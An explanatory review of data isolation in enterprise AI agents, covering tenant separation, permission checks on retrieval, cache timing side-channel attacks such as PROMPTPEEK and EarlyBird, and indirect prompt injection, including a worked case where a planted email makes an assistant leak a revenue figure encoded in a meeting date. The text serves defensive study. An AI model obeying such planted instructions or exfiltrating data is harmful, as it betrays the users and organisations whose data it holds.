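# Tenant isolation, query-time authorisation and untrusted retrieved text in enterprise AI agents

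## How enterprise agents read company data, and three ways it leaks

An enterprise AI agent is a language model connected to an organisation's records, such as documents, mail, calendars, customer files and system logs. On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and does not normally include a company's private files. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant text from a store and places it in the model's prompt before the model answers. An agent can also act, for instance by sending mail or updating a record.

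Microsoft 365 Copilot, a typical enterprise agent, draws on its user's emails, chats and documents. Microsoft describes it as a shared service, meaning that one system serves many organisations. Suppliers of such products often share hardware, models, search indexes or caches among customers because separate copies cost more. This sharing creates a security problem, because data from people who must not see one another's files passes through the same systems, and then through a model that may act on any text it receives.

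### One request, from question to answer

In an invented example, an employee in a manufacturer's finance department asks the company's assistant what the company agreed with a freight supplier about late deliveries, and tells it to email a summary to a colleague.

Before she asks, an indexing program collects the company's files and cuts them into chunks, passages that the system indexes and retrieves as single units. In the AWS guide *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions*, the default chunk is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) with a 20% overlap, so neighbouring chunks share about 60 tokens. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors, so a search can match "USA" with "United States of America", to use one of Microsoft's examples, even though the strings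 differ. The vectors go into an index, along with labels such as the department that owns the document.

When the employee signs in, an identity provider checks who she is and issues a signed credential. She is now the principal, meaning the authenticated user, service or agent on whose behalf the system makes a request. In Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution*, the application then passes her question and credential to an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the steps. The orchestrator queries the data store, adds the results to the prompt and sends it to the model. Her identity has to be passed along at every step, because the question alone doesn't show the data store who asked it. In AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants*, a demonstration system for clinics and hospitals, the credential carries the user's name, clinic and service tier, and these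 labels set the scope of document search, conversation memory and tool calls.

Some deployments keep a semantic cache of finished answers to avoid running the search and the model. *vCache* (2025) describes how such a cache embeds the incoming prompt, finds the nearest stored prompt and returns that prompt's answer if the similarity passes a threshold. Microsoft offers this as a setting in its gateway for model requests, where administrators can divide the cache by user or group but don't have to. Without that division, the finance employee could receive an answer that the system wrote for a director using files the employee cannot open. A permission check inside the search would not prevent this, because the cache returns the answer without running a search.

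If the cache holds nothing suitable, a retriever embeds her question and looks for the chunks with the nearest vectors. An access control list is a record, attached to a file or folder, of who may read it. The similarity score does not depend on this list, so the system has to apply it separately. Copilot's index covers all of an organisation's text files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, but Microsoft shows a result only to a user who already has access to the file. Microsoft describes results from the version that outside developers can call as "permission-trimmed at query time". This is called query-time authorisation, which means deciding, for each request, which items the principal may read before any of them reaches the model.

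The orchestrator now assembles the prompt from standing instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question. The model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first word. Many prompts open with the same instructions or the same long document, so the software that runs the model keeps a prefix cache, which stores intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt opens the same way. vLLM is an open-source engine for running models, and *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of its documentation, explains the lookup. The engine divides a prompt into fixed-length blocks and computes a fingerprint for each block from its own tokens and the previous block's fingerprint. A match on the third block therefore implies a match on the first two, and changing one word near the top prevents reuse of every later block.

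A prefix cache shortens the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins, when a prompt's opening is already cached. It doesn't change the model's output. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers keep entries for between about five minutes and 24 hours. To limit reuse, an operator can add a salt, an extra value that goes into the first block's fingerprint, so that only requests with the same salt can share entries. The salt is optional in vLLM.

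Finally, the model answers the first half of the request and calls a tool for the second half. A tool is a function, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code, that the surrounding software executes at the model's request. The result goes back into the prompt and the model continues. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as a loop of planning, choosing a tool, executing it and updating the stored state, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. The mail tool is also an exit channel, which is any route by which an agent can send data out. Links, image requests and other tool calls can be exit channels too. To display an image in an answer, the reader's browser must contact the address the model wrote, and that address can contain data.

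### Two scales of tenancy

A tenant is a customer, or a department treated like one, whose data must be kept separate from everyone else's on the same system.

In one case, a software supplier serves many customers. The AWS demonstration puts small clinics in a basic tier and hospitals in a premium tier, and customers in the same tier share infrastructure. In the other case, a single company has departments that should not all read one another's files. The finance employee's firm might use the arrangement in the AWS guide on permissions, where everyone shares one knowledge base and executives can search across several departments.

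The stakes differ between the two, and so does AWS's advice, though not consistently. The guide on permissions relies on a filter that the application attaches to each search. AWS warns that if the code building the filter fails open, users can see other groups' documents. It tells suppliers who need a compliance boundary between separate customers to give each customer its own knowledge base, with access limits enforced by the infrastructure. But in the clinic demonstration, several clinics share one knowledge base, and only a filter on the clinic's identifier separates their documents, although the infrastructure does enforce limits on conversation memory and patient records. A supplier could follow either document and believe it had followed AWS's recommendations.

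Companies share systems between tenants mostly to save money. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that duplicating the whole system for each tenant makes costs grow with the number of tenants rather than with usage. With 200 tenants and three models, full duplication requires 600 running model services instead of three shared ones. Sharing saves less than that ratio suggests because the three services must handle every tenant's traffic, but it avoids paying for idle copies for small customers. Microsoft describes the same trade-off for data stores. A separate store for each tenant gives cleaner isolation and simpler billing, but it costs more to run and is a poor choice for a supplier with many small tenants.

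Tenants can share part of a retrieval system without sharing their private data. *Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes a design in which all tenants use the same expensive base retrieval model, but each has its own document index and a small add-on to the model, trained only on that tenant's queries.

A single tenant can also contain groups that need separating from each other. Sun and Xiao report that commercial model services now confine their prefix caches to an organisation, workspace or account, but resellers and applications often serve many end users through one account, and teams inside an account may need separating too. Documents can need similar separation. In Microsoft's healthcare example, a patient may see only their own record, a clinician their own patients' records, and a clinical auditor everybody's. All of them could belong to one tenant, so a correct tenant label on every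 chunk would not settle most of the access decisions.

### Three leak paths and three controls

Data can leak through infrastructure that tenants share, such as a cache. Suppose a company suspects that a rival using the same model service is preparing a takeover bid. It guesses how the rival's memo opens and sends that text as a prompt. If the service shares its prefix cache across tenants and the answer starts sooner than it would for new text, someone has recently sent the same text. This only confirms a guess; recovering unknown text is harder and takes many such probes. A shared semantic cache can leak data more directly, by returning another user's answer.

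Data can also leak, without any attack, when a search returns text the user is not allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing give the example of a finance user who asks about engineering documents. A search that ranks by relevance alone puts the engineering chunks at the top because they match the question best. Secure retrieval requires each chunk to be both relevant and permitted to this user. Tools can cause the same leak, because agents often call them with their own credentials instead of the user's. An agent that fetches a file its user could not have opened is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them.

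The remaining leak comes through text that the user is allowed to read. Suppose the freight supplier's email contains a paragraph telling the assistant to add other suppliers' prices to any summary and copy the message to an outside address. The finance employee is allowed to read both the email and the prices, so every permission check passes and the prices leave the company anyway. The agent is now acting as the supplier's confused deputy. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that a model later reads while working for someone else. It works because the instructions and the retrieved material reach the model in one prompt, and models do not reliably tell them apart. Dehghantanha finds that markers around retrieved text and reminders to the model help but are not enough.

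Each path has a matching control. Operators can stop sharing caches and stores between tenants. They can check the asking user's permissions on each query, either during the search (pre-filtering) or by discarding forbidden results afterwards (post-filtering). They can also treat all retrieved text as possibly written by an attacker and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends versions of the first two controls together: no cache sharing across users, a partitioned vector store for each tenant, and a tenant credential that every component checks before serving data. The controls overlap a little. A separate store for each customer removes most of the risk that one customer's search returns another's files, but it doesn't keep the finance user from retrieving the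 engineering documents, which sit in the same customer's store. Neither separation nor permission checks would have stopped the supplier's email.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these controls comes from argument, laboratory tests, audits of live services and reports of attacks.

Unlike a test, an argument can cover every possible query, but it holds only if its assumptions do. Arceo and Narsing claim that their design never returns another tenant's documents, whatever the user asks. Their assumptions include correct ownership labels and a database that applies filters faithfully. They exclude timing and cache attacks, so the claim doesn't apply to the takeover memo. Similar arguments support information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would combine labels in a forbidden way.

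Laboratory tests of permission checks usually measure the cross-tenant leakage rate, the share of test queries for another tenant's data that return at least one forbidden chunk. Tests of planted instructions usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A leakage rate of zero is stronger evidence of security than an attack success rate of zero, because a filter applies the same rule to every query. An attacker who knows the defence can keep rewording an attack until it works, and a fixed list of test attacks does not capture this.

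Audits of live services show what operators had deployed on the date of the audit, which may differ from what their documentation recommends. An attack report needs only one working case to establish that a hole existed, but it cannot show how common such holes are, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts.

Dehghantanha grades sources from A (peer-reviewed, with reusable materials or formal proofs) through B (peer-reviewed without them) and C (preprints) to D (industry reports). That is a reasonable default for a survey, but a supplier's admission that its own product leaked would rank as D, even though it is better evidence of whether live systems leak than a peer-reviewed simulation is.

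The research is also uneven. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that most proposed protections for stored documents aim to remove personal details from the text, while preventing employees from reading what they should not gets much less attention. The review scored access control 0.65 for relevance and 0.17 for maturity on a scale from 0 to 1. Its search ended in July 2025, ten months before Arceo and Narsing presented their tests of permission checks.

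## What each control can guarantee in principle

### Relevance and permission

Arceo and Narsing rest their no-leak claim on a definition of what a search should return. Let $q$ be the query, $u$ the user, $d$ a document in the shared collection $D$, and $\theta$ the score a document must beat to count as relevant. $P(u,d)$ is the access policy, which gives either permit or deny. Secure retrieval returns this set:

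$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\land\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

A relevance score depends on the query and the document, not on the user. If an engineer and a finance employee type the same question, every document gets the same score for both. If only the engineer may read the top-scoring design file, no score threshold can show it to the engineer and hide it from the finance employee. A better embedding model would only rank the forbidden file first more reliably. Adding the user's department to the query would change the scores, but they would still measure similarity, and a user can change them by rewording the question.

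The access policy has to be a separate test. Pre-filtering and post-filtering both keep forbidden documents out of the prompt, but post-filtering can leave the user with almost no results. This happens because systems usually retrieve a fixed number of best matches, and forbidden chunks can fill most of those places before they are discarded.

Arceo and Narsing guarantee zero leakage for any set of queries, under four assumptions:

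- The authentication provider maps each credential to the correct tenant.
- The system attaches ownership labels when it indexes a document, and nobody can change them afterwards.
- The model may leak anything in its prompt, so the system has to keep forbidden text out of the prompt in the first place.
- The document store applies filters faithfully, where it supports filtering during the search.

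The pessimistic assumption about the model makes the guarantee stronger, because the guarantee does not depend on the model refusing a request. However, the guarantee covers only the prompt. A model can also repeat what it learned in training, which matters if a company has trained it further on internal files. For that case, *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposes that only people who may read every training document may use the resulting model.

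The other assumptions are easier to break in practice. Fixed labels stop an attacker from relabelling a file, but they preserve any mistake made at indexing. Bhatt and colleagues point out that access lists change as users gain and lose access, and that some lists are wrong. If somebody has mistakenly opened a salary folder to all staff, the filter will return salaries to any of them and still satisfy the definition. The check also has to run on the server, because a compromised client could skip it and call an unfiltered search.

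Arceo and Narsing count prompt injection among the attacks they cover, but they mean only a malicious tenant who writes deceptive instructions into a query to get another tenant's data. This attack fails because the filter takes the user's identity from the credential and ignores the wording of the query. Their use of the term does not include instructions inside a document that the user is allowed to read, which are a separate problem.

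### Removing a signal versus hiding it

Permission checks also don't stop response times from leaking information. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) gives each principal a secret salt, so that identical text from two principals produces different fingerprints throughout. This stops one tenant's request from matching another's entry in a prefix cache. A rival who guesses the text of a company's takeover memo now misses the cache whether or not the company has sent the memo. The delay therefore doesn't depend on what the company did, and the rival learns nothing more by repeating the probe, however often.

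This argument holds only if the secret stays secret, the fingerprint function has no practical collisions, and the system identifies the principal correctly. Addagada also ran a simulation in which attack success fell from 100% to 0%, but acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works, so the case for keyed separation depends on the argument alone.

An operator could instead leave the cache shared and add random delays. On one graphics processor, Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token without a cached opening and 32.8 with one, a gap of about 117 milliseconds. Averaging $n$ independent measurements shrinks the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so with ten times the noise the attacker needs about a hundred times as many measurements. Each repeat is slow because the attacker's own probe stays in the cache and has to expire before the next attempt,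 but a patient attacker can still collect enough measurements. Delays large enough to obscure the gap would also cancel much of the cache's speed benefit.

Larger cache blocks have a similar weakness. They make unknown free text infeasible to recover, because with 16 tokens per block and a vocabulary of 152,000, an attacker has to search about $10^{83}$ combinations per block. But many business prompts follow a template, such as a request for the transactions on a given account. An attacker who knows the template needs only one request to check whether someone recently looked up a particular account, whatever the block size. Emptying the cache between sessions is also only a partial defence, since an attacker can still probe during a session.

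A salt does not help with a semantic cache because, as Addagada notes, salting two entries differently doesn't make their embeddings any less similar. The operator has to partition the cache's index so that each lookup covers only the principal's own entries. A stricter similarity threshold would reduce wrong matches but not rule them out. The same reasoning favours giving each customer a separate document index, so that searches never include another customer's files, however closely they match.

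Separation only works between groups that have separate keys or indexes. If all of a company's staff share one cache key, an employee can still use response times to infer information about a colleague's prompts.

### The confused deputy

None of this applies when the harmful instruction is in text the user is allowed to read. *The Confused Deputy*, a short essay by Hardy, is the classic account of the underlying problem. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy attributes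 the failure to the compiler having two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using.

An agent with wider rights than its user can repeat this mistake. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access fetches the list. The system checked $P(\text{agent}, d)$ when it should have checked $P(u,d)$. Query-time authorisation fixes this by checking the employee's own rights.

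It doesn't fix the case where an outsider's text steers an agent that has only its user's rights. Bhatt and colleagues trace an example in which Bob, who cannot read Alice's mailbox, wants a confidential revenue figure from it:

1. Bob sends Alice an ordinary-looking email about a meeting, with a hidden request for the figure.
2. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, and the assistant reads Bob's email. Alice may read her own mail, so the permission check passes.
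3. The assistant searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's text, and finds the figure. Alice may read that too, so the check passes again.
4. The model writes a friendly reply that proposes a meeting date. The date encodes the figure.
5. Alice approves the draft, or the assistant sends it automatically. Alice has every right to email Bob.

Each check compared Alice's rights with the item or action and gave the correct answer. No check evaluated $P(\text{Bob}, d)$ for the revenue figure; the result would have been "deny". A more accurate filter on Alice's rights would still have allowed the message.

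Hardy's preferred remedy was to give the compiler a separate capability for each job, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and carries the right to use it. This works for a compiler because its programmer knows which write serves which purpose. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that an agent is harder to fix because the doubt is about what the user intended, not whom the agent serves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", thinks this weakness may never have a complete fix, and advises organisations to limit the damage instead. That is a judgement about current models, not a proof, but the argument about Alice's permissions needs only a model that sometimes obeys planted text.

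*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the record of who delegated authority to whom from the record of where each piece of text came from, and argues that a system must consult both before an agent acts. Ordinary authorisation checks use only the delegation record. Research defences such as CaMeL and FIDES also track the origin of text.

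Bhatt and colleagues propose a simpler extension, checking the permissions of everyone who will receive the output. Bob lacks permission to read the revenue figure, so it never enters the prompt. This would stop their attack even if the model followed all of Bob's instructions. The assistant would have little to draw on for outside correspondence, however, because a supplier can read almost none of a company's files. The researchers let Alice consent to the use of particular content when she reviews drafts. The system also needs the list of recipients before it searches. If the model can later produce an image address or call an outside tool, the data may reach someone whose permissions the system did not check.

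### What authorisation still limits

David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Permission checks then determine what the attacker can reach. If the finance employee's assistant acts with her rights, a hijacker can reach supplier prices but not the engineering files. If it acts through a service account that can read everything, the hijacker can too. An assistant acting with a director's rights is therefore a better target than one acting with a junior clerk's, even when both run the same software.

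A company can set the cap lower than the user's full rights. David C repeats a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant that has just opened a supplier's email would then have only the tools the company would give that supplier.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) comes close to this with a team of agents that pays invoices. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its access controls. The agent that reads supplier email has a capability, or access right, only for the inbox, so it cannot make a payment even if an email contains an instruction to do so. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads, capability limits of this kind cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%.

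The 7% is a test result, but the kernel does guarantee that an agent cannot call a tool for which it has no capability. Alhindi states that the kernel cannot judge whether a permitted call is right, so the agent that approves payments can still approve a false invoice. However, the kernel blocks forbidden calls whatever causes them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted because an ordinary model error can lead to the same forbidden call as an attack.

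### The three-part condition and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft by anyone who can get text in front of it. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack, which Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes as another case of the same pattern. Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to reach the agent, and a way to get the data out.

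Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, Meta says the agent should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The "changes state" condition is broader than Willison's because it also covers harms that send no data anywhere, such as when an instruction makes an agent delete a database. Willison (2025) welcomes the rule for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*.

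However, useful agents often need all three. To handle the finance employee's request, the assistant must read a supplier's email, look up confidential terms and send a message. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses do not fit its approach well, such as background processes where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

A designer can narrow one of the three properties without removing it. If an employee wants to email a colleague, the assistant can do the whole job with a mail tool that accepts only internal addresses, provided the message cannot load outside images when the colleague opens it. Meta suggests similar limits, including an assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders. An agent's configuration can also change during a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal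 systems. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes assigning permissions for each task, with a fixed filter that removes external email from any set that also allows database reads. Willison considers outside communication by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

The remaining agents, whose job is to write to outsiders using private data, have to fall back on human approval, which is a much weaker control. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Paying attention would not always help either, since Alice could carefully check her draft message to Bob and see only a meeting date.

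There is some evidence that better models might make the rule unnecessary. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, where automatic checks replace most human approvals. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suspects that a malicious software package could still get through. The result is good evidence that attacks have become harder, but it is only a success rate on those scenarios, whereas an agent with no exit channel cannot send data out even when the model is fooled.

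Companies also have to apply the Rule of Two to teams of agents. Alhindi points out that one agent can read untrusted email and pass the text to another that has sensitive access. Each agent may satisfy the rule while the team as a whole has all three properties.

### Threat models side by side

| Control | What it rules out | What its threat model or scope excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Cache keys for each principal (Addagada) | Learning from response times what another principal has cached | Prompt injection; inference from the model's answers |
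| Permission checks before the prompt (Arceo and Narsing) | Retrieval of documents the policy forbids | Timing and cache attacks; a compromised server; an insider with infrastructure access |
| At most two of three properties (Meta) | An injected instruction completing the path from untrusted text through private data to an outside action | Excessive privileges; agent mistakes; misinformation in an answer |

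None of the controls in the table makes another unnecessary. An agent that cannot send data to outside parties, for instance, can still show its own user a file that the user should not see. Even formally verified isolation leaves gaps, since seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels.

Cache keys and retrieval filters both depend on the identity attached to the request, so a credential that maps to the wrong tenant defeats both.

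## Laboratory experiments on shared inference caches

A prefix cache leaks between tenants because its chained block fingerprints, or hashes, depend only on the text:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j)$$

Neither formula contains the tenant's identity, so two tenants who send the same opening share cache entries, and the second one's answer starts sooner.

Addagada measured 149.6 milliseconds for a cold request and 32.8 for a cached one, using a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics processor and a prefix of 2,119 tokens. With a prefix of 1,447 tokens, the figures were 104.1 and 38.7. These timings come from the server's own counters, so they exclude the network delay a real attacker would face. The server's hit counter confirmed that the cold requests had not used the cache. A repeat on a laptop with a different engine gave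 1,861 milliseconds cold and 173 cached. The two set-ups share no code, so the leak probably comes from prefix reuse itself and not from a fault in one engine.

In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the gap widens with longer prefixes and larger models, and narrows on faster processors and busier servers. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters.

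### What three attacks recovered

PROMPTPEEK, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *I Know What You Asked*, rebuilds another user's prompt one token at a time. They tested it on SGLang, an open-source engine like vLLM, running a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100. SGLang's default scheduler moved requests with the longest cached match to the front of the queue, so a correct guess came back ahead of the wrong ones. The attacker then added that token to the known text and guessed the next. Later papers often call this a timing attack, but it relies on the order of responses rather than the time to first token.

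Wu and colleagues report success rates of 95% when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. All three rates include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack recovered 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace completely and 102 partly. When the attacker knew the template, the attack recovered 170 of the 180 inputs completely. In one case, 60 guesses revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height. Only one victim was sending prompts in these runs, and the guess counts exclude the filler requests that made the queue order visible.

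*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes EarlyBird, an attack that does use timing. The researchers built a chatbot on SGLang with a secret system prompt, the standing instructions that an application puts before every question. The attacker was on the same local network and had trained a model on a large collection of similar prompts to produce guesses. The researchers estimated that one uncached token adds less than half a millisecond, even on a 70-billion-parameter model, so the attacker timed each guess ten times and compared the results with ten timings of a deliberately wrong prompt. Recovering each token took about 5.6 guesses, or 111 requests.

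The attack had a reported success rate of 89%, but it usually recovered only the opening words of a prompt. Of 200 secret prompts, the 100 that leaked most yielded an average of 11.6 tokens each, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song and colleagues attribute the short recoveries to the guessing model rather than the timing, which suggests that an attacker with a better model would recover more.

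Their second experiment is closer to the takeover memo. They built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial service that sent every user's files through one developer account. An attacker with copies of 200 documents could tell, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate, which ones another user had uploaded. The documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, so cache hits and misses were easy to tell apart even over the internet. Separating caches by account would not have prevented this, because the victim and the attacker shared the developer account.

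In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked vLLM, which reuses only whole cached blocks, so an attacker gets no signal from guessing a single token correctly. Their attacker knew the template of a medical question-answering application and had to guess only what the patient typed. The attack recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases and the exact symptom description in 13.5%. Symptoms were probably harder to guess because people describe them in their own words, while disease names come from a fairly short list.

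### Why the success rates do not compare

Each attack's headline figure measures something different, so ranking the attacks by these figures would be misleading, although some later papers print them in one column.

| Attack | Engine | What the attacker has | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTPEEK (Wu and colleagues) | SGLang | A local copy of the model, no knowledge of the prompt | A prompt recovered fully or partly | 95% |
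| EarlyBird (Song and colleagues) | SGLang | A collection of similar prompts | One correct token | 89% |
| InputSnatch (Zheng and colleagues) | vLLM | The application's template | The exact disease name | 62% |

If an attacker gets each token right 89% of the time and the errors are independent, they will get all ten tokens in a sequence right only about 31% of the time. A 62% chance of learning a named patient's disease could be more harmful than either of the higher figures.

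Addagada sorts attacks by goal. Reconstructing unknown text takes the most requests. Picking the right prompt from a list of candidates takes requests in proportion to the list's length, and confirming one specific value takes a single request. This classification is useful for reading the literature, but Addagada classes PROMPTPEEK, Wu and colleagues' attack, as picking from a list and simulates it by comparing patterns of response times, which is not how it works. The proposed defence should still stop PROMPTPEEK itself, because a guess that matches nothing in the cache doesn't move up the queue.

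### A prompt with an account number in it

Prompts are harder to reconstruct when the cache shares only larger blocks of tokens. Song and colleagues simulated caches that required a match to cover a minimum number of new tokens. Their attack recovered 91.5% of tokens when the minimum was one and 49% when it was four. vLLM's default is 16, which makes guessing free text infeasible.

Templated prompts remain the exception. In Addagada's example, an application uses a form to fill in the prompt "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>", where the account number has eight digits. An attacker who uses the same application knows every other word, so there are $10^8$ possibilities instead of about $10^{83}$. At ten guesses a second, trying them all would take about 116 days, and the cache entry would expire long before then. If the attacker also knows the four digits that identify the branch,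 $10^4$ possibilities remain, and the search takes about 17 minutes.

Confirming a single guess, such as account 12345678, still takes only one request, or up to twelve if the same block contains a month the attacker doesn't know. An attacker with a list of 500 customers could find out which of them the bank's staff were dealing with that morning in a few thousand requests at most, without recovering the text of any prompt.

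However, one request is a minimum that assumes a clear signal. In Addagada's measurements, the cache saved about 0.055 milliseconds per token, so a single 16-token block saves about 0.9 milliseconds, which network delays can easily hide. The attacker can't repeat the request to get a clearer signal, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache. The signal is much stronger if a long stretch of fixed text follows the account number, because the hashes are chained and every later block hits or misses along with the number. An application that puts the form fields before 2,000 tokens of standard instructions is therefore much easier to probe than one that puts the fields last.

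### Salting the cache

The secret salt for each principal closes this leak. For a principal $p$, the server derives it from a secret key $K$:

$$\sigma_p = \text{HMAC}_K(p), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, \text{block}_0)$$

HMAC is a standard keyed hash whose output nobody can predict without the key. vLLM accepts an HMAC output in the `cache_salt` request field. Addagada measured that deriving the salted key added 1.3 microseconds.

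The operator's own software should set the salt from the user's credential. An application could get a similar separation by starting each prompt with the tenant's name, but a rival who can write prompts directly could type that name too.

Addagada's simulation of the defence, calibrated to the hardware measurements, used fixed delays of 5 milliseconds for a cache hit and 50 for a miss. The study did not include an attack on a salted server. The argument for salting depends on how keyed hashes work, so a live test would mostly check for implementation mistakes, such as a gateway that fails to set the field.

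The real cost of salting is lost reuse. If every user of an application sends the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, each principal's first request has to process them again. Addagada proposes to leave the common opening unsalted and add the salt at the first block where prompts diverge. Everyone who uses the application hits the common blocks, so a hit there says nothing about any one user, and chaining keeps everything after the salt private. For a 2,000-token common opening followed by 119 private tokens, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds. That keeps about 93% of the benefit of full sharing:

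$$\frac{149.6 - 41.2}{149.6 - 32.8} \approx 0.93$$

With a shared opening of 1,500 tokens, the estimate falls to 63%. Both figures are extrapolations from the earlier timings. vLLM's salt field applies to the whole chain, so this version would need a change to the engine.

The claim that the common opening reveals nothing confidential also does not always hold. EarlyBird targeted this kind of text, a system prompt that a company wanted to keep secret. Addagada acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that these openings often contain proprietary rules, and that recovering them is theft. Salting at the point of divergence protects what users type but leaves the opening exposed to anyone who can send prompts directly to the engine. It therefore suits instructions that the supplier would be willing to show to all its customers. If a customer has written its own instructions, the salt should come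 before them.

### Semantic caches need separate indexes

Salting does not protect semantic caches, which match by similarity. Adding the salt to the text before computing the vector would change the vectors somewhat, but two tenants' similar questions could still score above the similarity threshold.

These caches are also easier to probe, because a hit returns a finished answer in milliseconds while a miss can take several seconds, and the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact words. Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, to learn if a particular person had a particular condition. The test requests included one for a meeting agenda about a named patient's treatment. One probe detected 81.4% of the matching requests, and five differently worded probes detected 95.4%. The average false-positive rate was about 5%, but in the most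 important case, where the victim had asked about the same person with a different condition, it was 11.6% with one probe and 15.2% with five.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on a legal advice service that used GPTCache and recovered the meaning of 43% to 100% of queries, depending on the area of law. Song and colleagues object that the experiment did not deal with the attacker's own queries filling the cache and causing false hits, so the upper figures may be too high.

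Song and colleagues suggest replacing names, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders before the cache looks for a match. This added about 6 milliseconds per request, but they did not measure how much the attacker could still learn. A tool that looks for personal details will also miss a confidential project or a planned acquisition, and it does not stop the cache from returning an answer based on files the next user is not allowed to open. A separate index for each tenant addresses both problems between tenants, although Addagada, who recommends it, did not test it. If staff within a tenant have different access rights, the index has to be divided further.

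### Busy servers blur the signal

Most of these experiments ran on machines with little other traffic. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the timing signal on a vLLM server in use by real users, and then added artificial traffic.

The main measure was Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average hit and miss times divided by their spread. It fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two background programs began sending requests steadily. The study detected no further change with four or eight programs. The same drop appeared on a model split across two machines. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because the SGLang server shared its processor with the live vLLM service.

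A separate experiment estimated how often an attacker would be right. With no added traffic, one comparison gave the correct answer 69.5% of the time. Taking the majority result of nine independent comparisons would raise this to 89.5%. At the load level that was worst for the attacker, where artificial requests overlapped about 61% of the probing time, nine comparisons gave only 56%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The signal recovered a little when the server was fully busy. Abu Bakar suspects that bursts of traffic disturb the timings more than a constant load does, and the data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

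Wu and colleagues had already found that load matters, though for a different reason. PROMPTPEEK recovered nearly whole prompts with up to about 200 simulated users, but much less with more users, because new requests pushed the victim's entry out of memory before the attacker had finished. Together, 200 of these users sent less than one request a second. A large public service is far busier than that, but a company's internal assistant might not be.

 

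Abu Bakar says that contention is not a defence, and the attacker did better than chance at every level of load. An operator doesn't control how busy the server is, and an attacker can try again at night, when traffic drops. The study shows that a success rate from a quiet laboratory machine overstates the danger to a busy service, and that a failed attack in the middle of a working day doesn't mean sharing is safe.

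### Selective sharing or none

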